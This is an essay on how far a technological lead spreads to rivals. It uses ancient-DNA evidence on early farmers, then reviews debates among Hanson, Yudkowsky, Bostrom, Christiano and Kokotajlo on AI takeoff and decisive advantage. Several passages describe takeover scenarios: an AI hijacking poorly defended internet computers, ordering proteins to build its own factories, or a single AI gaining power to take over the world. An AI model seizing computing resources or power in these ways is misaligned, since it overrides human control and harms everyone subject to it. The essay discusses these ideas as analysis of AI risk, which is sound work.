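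Among 618 people who lived in Europe between 8,500 and 5,000 years ago, LaPolice and colleagues found that Anatolian ancestry stayed above 75 percent, falling by about 7.5 percentage points with each thousand kilometres from the starting point. *A three-population wave-of-advance model for the European early Neolithic* reports that early farmers in Spain still had more than 95 percent. To reproduce the pattern in their data, LaPolice and colleagues had to assume that only about one farmer in a thousand converted a forager in any given year. Even that is an upper limit, because it attributes all the forager ancestry to learning, when some could have come from marriage. Learning made the advance about 0.5 percent faster than migration alone.

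Slightly more learning would have greatly changed Europe's ancestry. In the simulations, more than three conversions a year per thousand farmers reduced Anatolian ancestry to below half across most of the map, although migrating farmers still drove the advance. This happens because converts have the same birth rates as other farmers and their descendants move on with the front. Suppose farming crosses Europe in 30 steps, and at each step local converts make up 1 percent of the pioneers. The original farmers' share at the far end is then 0.99^30, or 74 percent. If converts make up 5 percent, it is 21 percent.

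### Places where foragers learned

The results for Europe do not hold everywhere. In central Anatolia, according to *Late Pleistocene human genome suggests a local origin for the first farmers*, the local foragers took up farming themselves. Further west, Koptekin and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Anatolia*, sequenced 30 ancient people, including one who lived about 9,700 years ago at Girmeler. People there had lime-plastered floors, sickle blades and wheat, as eastern villagers did, but this person had no detectable eastern ancestry. One poorly preserved genome is weak evidence, and Girmeler was not yet a full farming village. When full farming villages appeared in the region about 9,000 years ago, most of their people had mixed ancestry, 28 to 53 percent of it local and the rest eastern.

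Morocco has evidence of both replacement and learning. At Kaf Taht el-Ghar, people who lived about 7,200 years ago had roughly 80 percent of their ancestry from European farmers. At Ifri n'Amr o'Moussa, a nearby, slightly younger site, people were almost entirely of local descent. The likely explanation, given in *Northwest African Neolithic initiated by migrants from Iberia and Levant* (2023), is that migrants brought farming and local groups soon adopted it. Further east, Lipson, Ringbauer and colleagues (2025) studied nine people from Algeria and Tunisia in *High continuity of forager ancestry in the Neolithic of the eastern Maghreb*. Two of the people from Doukanet el Khoutifa, a Tunisian site with domestic sheep or goats and cattle, had about 92 percent local ancestry.

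| Place | Years ago | Ancestry from foragers |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 9,000 to 6,000 | no trace of local foragers, though up to about 10 percent could escape notice |
| Kaf Taht el-Ghar, Morocco | 7,200 | about 20 percent |
| 30 sites in southeastern, southern and central Europe | 8,000 to 4,000 | 4 to 38 percent |
| Villages in western Anatolia | 9,000 to 8,000 | 28 to 53 percent |
| Doukanet el Khoutifa, Tunisia | 7,000 to 6,350 | about 92 percent in two people, about 76 percent in three others |
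| Ifri n'Amr o'Moussa, Morocco | 7,000 | 90 percent or more |
| Girmeler, Anatolia | 9,700 | all, as far as one genome can show |

Once people farmed, they seem to have learned from other farmers easily. Koptekin and colleagues recorded 58 traits, such as burial customs, house types and pottery, at 16 villages around the Aegean and in southwest Asia. Villages close together tended to have similar customs (a correlation of 0.49 between distance in space and difference in culture). After the researchers allowed for geography, genetic similarity had almost no correlation with cultural similarity (−0.03). The records are coarse, since each lumps together centuries of a village's life, and small movements such as marriages between villages could have carried customs without showing up in the DNA. Even so, this is very different from the spread of farming to foragers, where only one farmer in a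 thousand converted a forager. Farmers already lived in settled villages, stored food and tended animals, so adopting a neighbour's pottery or burial custom was a small change, whereas a forager had to change a whole way of life.

### What tipped the balance

Population growth probably mattered most. LaPolice and colleagues start their model with twenty farmers on land that would support one forager, a ratio they take from earlier research. Farmers who can fill land that densely don't need to fight for it. If farmers filled a valley first and every forager then joined them, forager ancestry would be 1 part in 21, about 5 percent. High Anatolian ancestry doesn't prove that the foragers died violently or even that their numbers fell, because the farmers may simply have outgrown them.

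Growth also limited the time for learning. At a kilometre a year, the front would cross a band's 50-kilometre-wide territory in two generations. Foragers in western Anatolia had far longer because they lived farther from the first farmers, but time alone didn't make them farmers. Settled villages existed to their east by about 9000 BCE, but full farming villages did not appear in their region until about 7000 BCE, despite contact and no major geographical barrier.

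Many of the foragers who kept their land had found something they could adopt bit by bit. At Doukanet el Khoutifa people began keeping herds but still gathered land snails and made the same kinds of stone tools, and they left no sign of domestic crops. Baltic foragers took up pottery. *Paleogenomic Evidence for Multi-generational Mixing between Neolithic Farmers and Mesolithic Hunter-Gatherers* reports that the whole transition there was gradual, with little or no ancestry from incoming farmers. Adopting a new practice gradually is less risky, because a forager who keeps a few goats badly can still hunt, while one who gives up hunting to grow crops may starve if they farm badly.

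Climate probably helped the Baltic foragers as well, because Near Eastern crops grew poorly in the short northern summers and gave farmers less advantage there. None of these studies measures that effect, and climate would not explain the Tunisian case, because winters there suit wheat.

Learning and intermarriage continued after the farming front had passed. LaPolice and colleagues estimate that foragers converted to farming at a rate of 0.7 per thousand farmers a year, based on people who lived more than 6,500 years ago, and 1.3 based on those who lived less than 5,500 years ago. On the lower Danube in Romania, one person who lived well after farming arrived had mostly forager ancestry and some Anatolian ancestry. Foragers who survived the first few centuries could still take up farming or marry farmers, but by then farmers held most of the good land.

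### How much of the farmers' lead leaked away?

Hanson's claim that farmers' leads were small because farming spread to their neighbours fits Tunisia well and Europe badly. He estimated that invading farmers made up 20 to 50 percent of the later population, but Anatolian migrants supplied more than 75 percent of the ancestry of Europe's early farmers. His estimate may be closer for Europeans alive today, but that would be because herders from the steppe north of the Black Sea moved in about 5,000 years ago, displaced some of the farmers and diluted the Anatolian share. The original foragers account for only 10 to 15 percent of modern European ancestry.

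Other evidence fits Hanson's view better. Farming arose in several genetically distinct populations of the Fertile Crescent, so it never belonged to one small band, as the first human innovations may have. Europe's foragers also left a much larger share of living people's ancestry than Neanderthals did, as his trend would predict. Tsoupas and colleagues tried to measure the difference directly. They estimate that about 5 percent of contacts between foragers and farmers brought forager genes into farming groups, but their range runs from 0.2 to 18 percent. The low end is below their estimate for Neanderthals and modern humans, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

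The European case also counts against a simple reading of Hanson's rule that displacement dominates where lineages cannot share information. Foragers and farmers were one species and lived near each other for centuries, so information could pass between them, but too few people acted on it before the farmers multiplied. Displacement requires only that neighbours learn slowly compared with how fast the front-runner grows.

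### Whose gains count?

Farming let Europe as a region feed many times more people, but if we count descendants, as Hanson does, most of that gain went to the families of western Anatolia. Foragers along the Rhine or the Ebro gained nothing from farming nearby unless they or their children joined in. Those who joined shared fully in the farmers' growth, so a few who did so early may have more living descendants than whole bands that kept foraging.

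Counting descendants can also mislead. No Neanderthal community has existed in the last 40,000 years, but about six and a half billion people carry roughly 2 percent Neanderthal ancestry. Together they have as much Neanderthal DNA as 130 million Neanderthals would have had. There were never anywhere near that many Neanderthals, so by this measure they did better from the arrival of modern humans than they ever had alone.

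The farmers gained mainly in numbers. LaPolice and colleagues note that researchers associate the switch to farming with poorer nutrition and more disease, so the farmers who spread across Europe may individually have been worse off than the foragers whose land they took.

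## Would the discoveries of a self-improving AI leak to its rivals?

Europe's foragers could learn farming, but too few did before the farmers outgrew them. An AI's rivals might likewise be able to learn from it, but not in time. In November 2008, in the comments under Yudkowsky's chimpanzee dialogue, Hanson asked why one AI's discoveries would not soon reach the others in a society like ours that also had several AIs. He asked about machines because Yudkowsky had just explained why people could not adopt an improved brain design. Hanson called this the key point and said he had been waiting for Yudkowsky to argue it.

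### Hanson's leaky race

A day earlier, in *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson had described how he expected the race to go for whole-brain emulation, the kind of AI he felt he understood best. In his scenario, few investors are interested while a project with a 1 percent chance of success costs a trillion dollars, but dozens of groups try once the cost falls below a billion. Most fail within a decade, and the others learn from their failures. Eventually one group produces a sane, cooperative emulation, and the news draws enormous investment to its competitors. Hanson could not think of many different ways to emulate a brain, so he expected the competitors to be working along similar lines, with the leader hardly more than a year ahead.

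The leader would then have to make its emulation cheaper to run. Hanson expected large savings at first and much smaller ones later, with most of the total coming from many small improvements. Suppliers, marketing and regulators would matter too, so the first group with a working emulation might not be the first to sell one or make one cheaply. The leader could still earn trillions, and its country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did.

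Shulman doubted that information would leak so freely. Google and the hedge fund Renaissance kept technical secrets for months, and armies kept them for much longer. The Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because many nuclear scientists sympathised with communism, but it kept its secrets from Germany better. A brain emulation project could choose its workers for loyalty. It could scan a few trusted experts, run millions of copies, and regularly restore them from old backups to keep their loyalty from drifting. Hanson replied that he had claimed only that human projects leak far more than early humans leaked to chimpanzees, not that nobody keeps secrets. He also doubted that the copies would stay united, since twins fight and ideologues split into factions.

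Both could be right about secrecy. A secret that lasts six months hardly matters if the leader needs ten years to exploit it, but it may be decisive if the leader needs six weeks.

### Why Yudkowsky expected the lead to stay local

Yudkowsky thought that leaks would come too late and that rivals could not use much of what leaked. He started from what he called the "protected level", the part of a system that makes improvements but hardly changes itself. People have improved their tools and ideas for thousands of years while the brain that produces them has stayed much the same. Natural selection also shaped every animal while its own procedure hardly changed, apart from rare inventions such as sex. An AI that could rewrite its own code would have no protected level. For example, a programmer might ask it for a better way to store and retrieve memories. If the AI uses the old method itself,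 it can switch to the new one and do all its later design work with a better memory.

Hanson compared AI self-improvement to people using computer tools to make better computer tools, an idea pursued by Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. Yudkowsky, in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, called the comparison flabbergasting. He argued that someone who buys a mouse still thinks with the same brain. A mouse also works for all its buyers because they have much the same hands and brains, whereas a change to one AI's memory helps another AI only if their memories work in similar ways.

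He expressed the effect on growth in two equations. If a designer of fixed ability works steadily, its total output y depends only on time, so y = f(t). If the output determines how fast the designer works, then dy/dt = f(y). For example, a saver who spends the interest on a bond receives the same sum every year, for a total of y = mt. If the saver reinvests the interest, it compounds, and dy/dt = my.

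Yudkowsky also imagined chip designers who run as software on their own chips, at a time when chips double in speed every 18 months. The first doubling takes 18 months. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes nine months, and the one after that four and a half. A rival that always copies the leader's chips a month late would at first be a small fraction of a doubling behind, but by the fifth doubling, which takes about five weeks, it would be almost a whole doubling behind.

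Yudkowsky didn't think the chip example was realistic. He expected a real self-improving AI either to stall, because each improvement made too few others possible, or to run away. Anything in between would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. Hanson compared this argument to the business plans of dot-com companies. Most possible sales curves are either very slow or very fast, yet hardly any company ever sees the fast kind. He added that growth often leads to more growth without running away, as when a larger population has more ideas or cheaper transport allows bigger factories. He expected the whole world to speed up together unless the barriers between AI projects were more like the one between humans and chimpanzees than like those around early farmers and industrialists.

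The two men disagreed on four questions that determine how high those barriers are. Large language models, which arrived about a decade later, provide evidence on all four.

### One big insight or many small ones?

Yudkowsky uses "insight" to mean knowledge that makes a wide range of problems much easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. He guessed at different times that about ten insights, or perhaps only one or two important ones, separated the AI of the time from human ability. Hanson instead compared minds to cities. In a 2010 post, he pointed out that nobody fears a brilliant theory of cities that would let its inventors build a city vastly better than all others, because cities work well when people get a great many details right.

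The number of insights needed affects the size of a lead even if nothing leaks. Suppose AI has to become a thousand times better, and that this takes n equally valuable insights, which projects find by luck without learning from one another. When an average project has found n insights, a fairly lucky one will have found about √n more. If n is 100, the lucky project is ten insights ahead and about twice as good. If n is 10, it is roughly three ahead and eight or nine times as good. If n is 1, a project that finds the insight is a thousand times better than those that have not. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why Hanson could expect small leads without assuming perfect leakage.

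*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay from the time of GPT-4's release in 2023, scores the predictions from the debate that events had tested by then. It finds that progress has looked more like Hanson's account. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had described GPT-4 as improving on GPT-3 through a hundred little things. But the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, is probably as close to Yudkowsky's idea of a big insight as the field has come. A big insight produces a lasting lead only if its discoverers keep it to themselves, and other firms soon built their own models on the transformer. Nearly all large language models now use it.

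Yudkowsky has since claimed some credit, telling the AI researcher Richard Ngo that GPT-3 had a simpler design and handled a wider range of tasks than he had expected, so reality had turned out even further from Hanson's view than his own view was. The essay found no clear prediction of such a simple, general system in the original debate, although Yudkowsky had said that an AI able to do one demanding human job would be able to learn many others. Whether or not he predicted it, a simple design that works for almost everything leaks more easily, because a rival has less to copy.

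### Compatible or incompatible designs?

In 2008, almost every AI project had its own architecture, the design that determines how a system learns and stores what it knows. Someone writing a chess program could get a database of past games but not another program's understanding of chess. Yudkowsky thought that even two copies of the same program would have trouble sharing what they learned. If both saw an apple for the first time, each would form its own concept of it, and their later thoughts about apples would in effect be in different languages. Code improvements would also be hard to share, since a system could change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to a system with a different design.

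Yudkowsky conceded that a major insight might be worth selling. But to use it, the buyer AI would have to understand what the new algorithm was for and how to fit it into its own design. An AI that could do this could already do AI research, and he expected the takeoff to have begun by then.

Hanson replied in *Shared AI Wins* that nearly every technology starts out in many forms, such as steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes, and then settles on a few. He said commercial firms try harder than visionaries to match standards. He thought loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share enough to build on one another's work.

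*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* calls Hanson the clear winner on whether AI designs would converge, because the field has settled on neural networks and, to a large extent, on transformers. A better transformer would help with speech, text and images. Developers routinely take a network that someone else has trained and adapt it to a new task. If two image generators share a design and training data, developers can also combine them by averaging their parameters, the numbers that store what each has learned.

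One commenter on the essay agreed with Yudkowsky, writing that two language models cannot improve each other by exchanging what they have learned internally, and that developers mostly train new systems without reusing old ones. The disagreement is partly about what counts as sharing. Separately trained language models store what they know in different ways, much as in Yudkowsky's apple example. He expected this to keep know-how inside each project, but people can read about a method and build it into their own system. Developers can also train one model on another's written answers, which is called distillation. Yudkowsky thought that AIs would need a special language for trading knowledge, but human language has worked fairly well.

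Shared designs let a rival use whatever gets out, though they do not cause leaks. In the years the essay covers, a great deal got out because researchers published it. A laboratory that stops publishing still has staff who can leave. A comment on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a 2023 reply to Hanson, describes a laboratory that makes a crucial discovery and pauses to work on safety. Employees who do not share its worries might join a less cautious competitor and take their knowledge of the new architecture with them.

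### Content or architecture?

Hanson also expected small leads because he thought a mind consists largely of what it knows. *Two Visions of Heritage* describes the innovations in human cells, minds and economies as mostly modular content, which accumulates steadily within a design that seldom changes. He later gave the example of people with somewhat better brains living alone in a forest. The rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it has so much more accumulated knowledge. An AI with a superior architecture would be in a similar position if it could not draw on everyone else's content. In Yudkowsky's view, as Hanson described it, a small team of geniuses finds the right architecture and their AI reinvents nearly everything else from raw data.

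Their test case was Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat and his colleagues had been entering common-sense facts into a computer by hand since the 1980s. Lenat's theory was that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little, and Hanson found this plausible. Yudkowsky suggested replacing all the English words in Cyc with random symbols and asking what the system still understood. He thought it understood nothing except some simple mathematics. He added that one can train a chimpanzee to hold up signs that say "Paris", "is capital of" and "France", but cannot explain to it that Paris is the capital of France.

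Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. It now has some 25 million entries, according to its makers, but language models do almost everything better. By 2011 Hanson conceded that Cyc might have had too little information or stored it in the wrong form. In *Shared AI Wins* he had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Developers build language models in roughly that way, training them on enormous quantities of text without entering facts by hand. But the text contains much of what people have worked out over the centuries, and Hanson had told Yudkowsky in the same exchange that an AI would have to inherit "big chunks" of this heritage. He was wrong about how an AI would get its content, but right that it would need a great deal.

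For Yudkowsky, the best evidence was AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind announced in 2017. It learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games, and became stronger than earlier versions that had studied them. Yudkowsky wrote that it had discarded all human knowledge of Go and played better as a result. Hanson thought this was very weak evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* says that DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II still needed human games to get started. It adds that the report on Google's PaLM 2 language model lists 18 authors for the data section, more than for the architecture section. The essay leaves the question open because the answer depends on whether future AI will be more like AlphaGo Zero or GPT-4.

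Whether discoveries leak depends partly on what the AI learns from. Most AI developers use the same books and websites, so a front-runner cannot keep these to itself. More recent language models also learn by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, which is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned. A firm can keep what its models discover this way private.

### Dependence on others or self-sufficiency?

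Yudkowsky accepted that computing had developed much as Hanson would expect. In *Total Nano Domination* he observed that computers help engineers design better computers, yet no firm or country ever turned this into a lasting advantage and took over the world. He attributed this to their dependence on others. However good Engelbart's software became, for example, Engelbart still had to buy chips from Intel and electricity from the power company, and he could not improve either. Yudkowsky guessed that someone given a modern computer in 1950 could not use it to take over the world, because they would have no chip factories. He thought someone might manage it with a machine that could build almost anything from common materials, including copies of itself.

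Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, applies the arithmetic of a nuclear reactor to self-improvement. He asks whether a self-improving AI, or a world population of them, could pass the point at which each improvement leads to more than one other. The world could pass that point without any single project doing so. If each improvement makes 1.2 further ones possible on average, and one project makes a tenth of them while other firms, universities and chip makers make the rest, progress in the world as a whole keeps accelerating. But inside the project, each improvement leads to only 0.12 others, so a project that cut itself off to guard its secrets would soon stall.

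The paper uses "intelligence combustion" for the view that Yudkowsky cautiously attributes to Hanson. On this view, no single AI matters much compared with an economy of seven billion people, and the world economy contributes far more to AI than any AI contributes to itself. In the "intelligence explosion" that Yudkowsky expected, an AI improves its own software and buys or steals more computers, so it need not wait for new chip factories.

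A self-sufficient project could also be very hard for rivals to catch up with. Yudkowsky imagined emulations that think ten thousand times as fast as people, so they would do nearly a year of research in fifty minutes. Human organisations learn each other's secrets through publications, gossip and people changing jobs, all of which would be far too slow.

Hanson thought that futurists tend to underestimate how much people depend on one another. In *Dreams of Autarky* he noted that many of them imagine self-sufficient colonies in space, though hardly anyone wants to build colonies under the sea or in Antarctica, which would be easier. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could order custom proteins by mail and use them to build its own microscopic factories. Hanson was struck by how much intelligence Yudkowsky attributed to a "week-old box" that had visibly done nothing yet except order a few proteins.

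Since then, AI has depended heavily on outside suppliers. In 2008, Yudkowsky suspected that a current desktop computer, or even one from 1996, could run a roughly human-level mind. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* instead traces the modern boom to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network whose makers used graphics chips to train a much larger network than they otherwise could have. Between 2012 and 2020, the computing power behind leading systems doubled every six months, a 65,000-fold increase. Yudkowsky told Ngo that this reflected the limits of the researchers rather than a basic fact about computer science. A commenter on the essay saw some merit in this view, because newer models were matching others ten times their size. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result, but so far the leading firms have used the savings to build larger systems.

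AI's dependence on chips makes it harder for a small project to race ahead unnoticed. It does not make leaks more useful, though, because a rival that learns the leader's methods still needs the chips to apply them. A leader with many more chips could keep its lead even if it published everything.

In 2023 Hanson restated his objection that a runaway takeoff would require one venture to keep all others from using its key innovation throughout the explosive period. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* answers that a superintelligence could create a highly productive economy of its own, whatever the human one was like. A commenter replied that this answer is circular because the AI would become superintelligent only after the rapid growth that the argument is supposed to explain.

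Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Hard Takeoff* avoids this circularity. He imagined an AI of modest ability improving itself so slowly that its next planned changes would take fifty years. The AI might take over poorly defended computers on the internet, which he thought would require patience with machine code more than genius, or find a legal way to rent more computing power. Even if ten thousand times as much made it only ten times faster at improving itself, that could be enough to turn stalled progress into runaway growth. Leaks would not help rivals much in this case, because they could copy the method but not use the computers the AI had already taken.

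### Who predicted better?

The essay's test is how surprised someone who believed each man in 2008 would have been by later events.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Verdict of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc promising? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Would emulations come before other AI? | Probably, by a small margin | No | Yudkowsky, but only slightly |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Yes, once designs converge | No | Hanson |
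| Do improvements in one project help others? | Yes | Rarely | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Does progress come from a few big insights? | No, from many small ones | Yes | Hanson, but open to dispute |
| Does architecture matter more than human content? | No | Yes | Unclear |

The essay concludes that Hanson did a little better overall, with arguments for anything from a tie to a clear win. The tally should not count for much, because the same convergence on neural networks decided two of its tests, sharing what systems have learned and sharing improvements. One commenter on the essay credited Yudkowsky with being right about the early arrival of AI and its very general designs, and Hanson with being right about the importance of computing power, huge investment and large projects that sell their products to the world. Hanson's points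 matter more for leakage. In 2023 he still wrote that the next great speed-up in economic growth was likely within "the next few centuries".

The emulation result also weakens one of Hanson's own arguments. He expected the leading project to be hardly more than a year ahead because there were few ways to emulate a brain and every project would be copying the same original. Other kinds of AI had no original to copy, but their designs converged anyway, which supports his more general claim about how technologies settle on standards.

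In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* (2008), Yudkowsky allowed that programmers might gradually push an AI up to average human ability without its being able to improve itself, but he thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree. Language models have come close to this, because people using ever more chips did most of the work of improving them. He ruled out such an AI continuing to improve smoothly to the level of a very smart human and slightly beyond without gaining the insight to set off an intelligence explosion. This could not be tested in 2023, when people still did nearly all AI research.

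## How long a lead would be enough to dominate everyone else?

Hanson expected that in a race to emulate the human brain, the leader would be hardly more than a year ahead. How much a year matters depends on how fast capability is growing. If capability doubles every d years and the follower lags by L years, the leader is 2^(L/d) times as capable. With a one-year lag, the leader is only 1.05 times as capable if doubling takes 15 years, as in the industrial economy, but twice as capable if it takes a year and 4,096 times as capable if it takes a month.

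### Adding leakage

That formula takes the lag as given, but the lag depends on how quickly the follower learns from the front-runner. Let A be the front-runner's capability and F the follower's. The front-runner grows at rate a. The follower grows at rate b through its own work, and imitation closes a fraction m of the gap per unit of time:

dA/dt = aA

dF/dt = bF + m(A − F)

Now let r = F/A, the follower's level as a share of the front-runner's. Dividing the second equation by A, and subtracting ar because A is itself growing, gives

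dr/dt = m − (m + a − b)r

If r is small, the right-hand side is positive and the follower catches up. If r is large, the follower slips back. In between, r settles at

r = m/(m + a − b)

Suppose the front-runner's growth rate a exceeds the follower's rate b by 1 per year. Without leakage, the front-runner's relative lead would grow about 2.7-fold every year. If the leakage rate m is 4 per year, which would close almost two-thirds of a fixed gap in three months, the follower settles at 4/5, or 80 percent, of the front-runner's level. If m is 0.25 per year, closing the same share takes four years, and the follower settles at 0.25/1.25, or 20 percent. Even slow leakage therefore stops the relative lead from growing without limit.

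If growth and leakage both speed up tenfold, the ratio doesn't change, because 40/(40 + 10) is still 80 percent. But if only growth speeds up tenfold, a follower at 80 percent drops to 4/14, or 29 percent, and a follower at 20 percent drops to about 2 percent. Yudkowsky's emulations are an extreme case, because they think ten thousand times as fast as people while secrets still spread through gossip and job changes.

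Once r, the ratio of the follower's capability to the front-runner's, has settled, both sides grow at rate a, and the follower needs ln(1/r)/a years to reach the front-runner's present level. With r at 80 percent and a at 2 per year, that lag is about six weeks. If everything happens ten times faster, the lag shrinks to about four days, but r is still 80 percent.

### Bostrom's comparison of lags and takeoffs

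In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared the typical lag between projects with the length of the takeoff. In a fast takeoff, lasting hours, days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before any other had started. In a slow one, lasting many years or decades, several projects would take off at the same time and none would get overwhelmingly far ahead. A moderate takeoff, lasting months or a few years, could have either outcome.

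To find typical lags, he looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both badly wanted. The last three columns of the table show how large a factor the same lag would produce at different growth rates, calculated from his figures with the first formula.

| Technology | First to have it | Lag of the other superpower | Doubling every 15 years | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
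|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 month | 1.004 | 1.06 | 2 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 months | 1.02 | 1.3 | 16 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 months | 1.02 | 1.3 | 16 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States | 36 months | 1.15 | 8 | 69 billion |
| Atomic bomb | United States | 49 months | 1.2 | 17 | 560 trillion |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States | 60 months | 1.3 | 32 | over a billion billion |

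The largest numbers are unrealistic, since any takeoff would run into physical limits long before reaching them. But they show why Bostrom thought an ordinary lag could be decisive in a fast takeoff and unimportant in a slow one. His examples probably understate how long most rivals would take to catch up, because he compared two superpowers that were spending heavily to match each other. Britain tested its first atomic bomb seven years after the United States, France fifteen years after and China nineteen.

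Lags have shortened over the centuries. China kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years, and Europeans learned to make porcelain only in the eighteenth century, at least a thousand years after the Chinese. Academic researchers discovered two central ideas of modern cryptography in 1976 and 1978, only a few years after British government cryptographers had discovered them in secret. Bostrom doubted that lags could shrink to nothing, since some projects will always have better staff or better luck. A rival that has bet on a different approach may need many months to switch, even if it can watch everything the leader does. One reader asked why a rival with access to the leader's code could not just run it. Another replied that the code might be written for different computers, and that a rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing.

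Bostrom also thought that leakage might weaken as the gap grew. A follower may lag so much that it can no longer use what the leader discovers, just as a cyclist who falls too far behind loses the shelter of the rider in front. The leakage formula can include this effect if m shrinks in proportion to the follower's relative level, so that m = kr. The follower then settles at 1 − (a − b)/k, provided that k is larger than a − b. With a − b at 1 and k at 4, that is 75 percent, not much worse than before. With k at 0.25, the follower's relative level falls towards zero. The size of k depends a good deal on the foundation that the rivals share.

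An AI might be better than a human organisation at keeping secrets. Firms grow less efficient as they get larger, partly because employees have their own aims and sometimes sell or leak what they know. The parts of an AI system need not have separate aims, so a rival might have no one to bribe or hire away.

Bostrom also argued that a lead can become decisive even when two takeoffs overlap. Suppose a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to AI that does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. If a rival starts six months later and moves at the same pace, the leader finishes in month 12, while the rival reaches the nine-month mark in month 15. The lag stays at six months, but the leader gains far more capability in its last three months than in its first nine.

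### Christiano's nearly equal runners-up

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, succeeded Hanson in arguing against a runaway leader. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says that he took over the gradualist side of the debate as brain emulation came to look less likely than machine learning.

Christiano first set out his view in a guest section of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter. He wrote that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or in wartime through one country or coalition. A small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the group's size. The group will normally sell or lease its technology, because a technology is worth more when more people use it.

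He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That is a little over 13 doublings. In an economy that doubles every 15 years, the team would need a lead of about 200 years. If capability doubled every month, a lead of about 13 months would be enough.

A reader objected that the team need not outproduce the world if it could overpower the armies that mattered, or steal faster than others produced. Christiano answered that a thousandfold increase would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, so a firm that became rich through AI was more likely to have its assets seized than to seize other people's. He allowed that if AI research suddenly went from a small part of the economy to the most important part, a company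 with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent of what mattered. But he thought others would probably see such a change coming.

Christiano's best-known argument, in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build AI slightly below human level before anybody builds human-level AI. The slightly worse AI would already bring growth almost as fast and military power almost as great, so the best system would have rivals nearly as capable when it arrived. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two Oxford researchers, also argued that a slow takeoff would give competitors time to catch up, and that commercial developers would probably license copies of their systems. They expected this to keep the short-term balance of power closer to the existing one.

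Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* reconstructs the last step of Christiano's argument. The runners-up could resist the leader fairly effectively and would soon reach its present level, though it would have advanced further by then. The page adds that this might fail if progress were gradual until AI was somewhat below human ability and then jumped. The runners-up would have only the earlier, narrower kind of AI, which might be no match for the new one. Christiano's conclusion therefore depends on the leader's last advance being small.

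The lead needed also depends on how fast everyone is moving. Christiano described the future as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. If the industrial economy doubles every 15 years, doubling would then take between 18 months and about eight weeks. A rival one year behind would face a leader 1.6 times as capable at the slow end of this range and about 100 times as capable at the fast end. At the fast end, a rival would have to be within two and a half weeks of the leader to have 80 percent of its capability.

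### Kokotajlo's thirty-year lead

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, used this arithmetic to argue against Christiano. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he accepted Christiano's forecast of how fast AI would advance but still saw at least a 30 percent chance that a single project, or a single AI, would become able to take over the world.

Kokotajlo began with military history, applying the Elo ratings used in chess to countries. A chess player rated 400 points above another wins roughly 90 percent of the time. He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state would have been at least 400 points ahead of the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships made those steamships obsolete in turn. A fighter plane could shoot down planes thirty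 years older until its ammunition ran out. He thought the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910.

He presented these as an amateur's judgements, and some are shaky. A reader pointed out that Germany in 1939 depended on foreign trade and on fuel and steel that the world of 1910 could not have supplied. A German army sent back to 1910 might have won its first battles and then run out of petrol. The comparisons of ships and planes are better documented, but they show only that one weapon could beat another, not that a country with the better weapons could occupy a continent.

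From these cases Kokotajlo inferred that a thirty-year lead was enough for world domination in the industrial era. If the future is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. By the first formula, a thirty-year lead with a 15-year doubling time gives a fourfold advantage, as does a 3-year lead with an 18-month doubling time or a 0.3-year lead with a doubling time of about eight weeks. In effect, he conjectures that a fourfold advantage has always been roughly enough.

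Christiano's figure was 10,000-fold, but the two men had different front-runners in mind. A country with a fifth of the world's resources that becomes four times as productive matches the rest of the world combined. A team with a billion dollars has roughly a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, so a fourfold advantage would make no visible difference. A commenter told Kokotajlo that the thirty-year figure applies to something that is already large.

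To explain how a project could get so far ahead, Kokotajlo imagined projects that discover ideas and either publish or hoard them. Everyone can use the published ideas, but only the discoverer can use the hoarded ones. If there are 1,000 public ideas, and the leader has hoarded 100 and the runner-up 50, the leader can use 1,100 ideas and the runner-up 1,050. The leader stays ahead even though the rest of the world finds most of the new ideas, because it can use those too. Kokotajlo was answering the common objection that a project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined to pull ahead.

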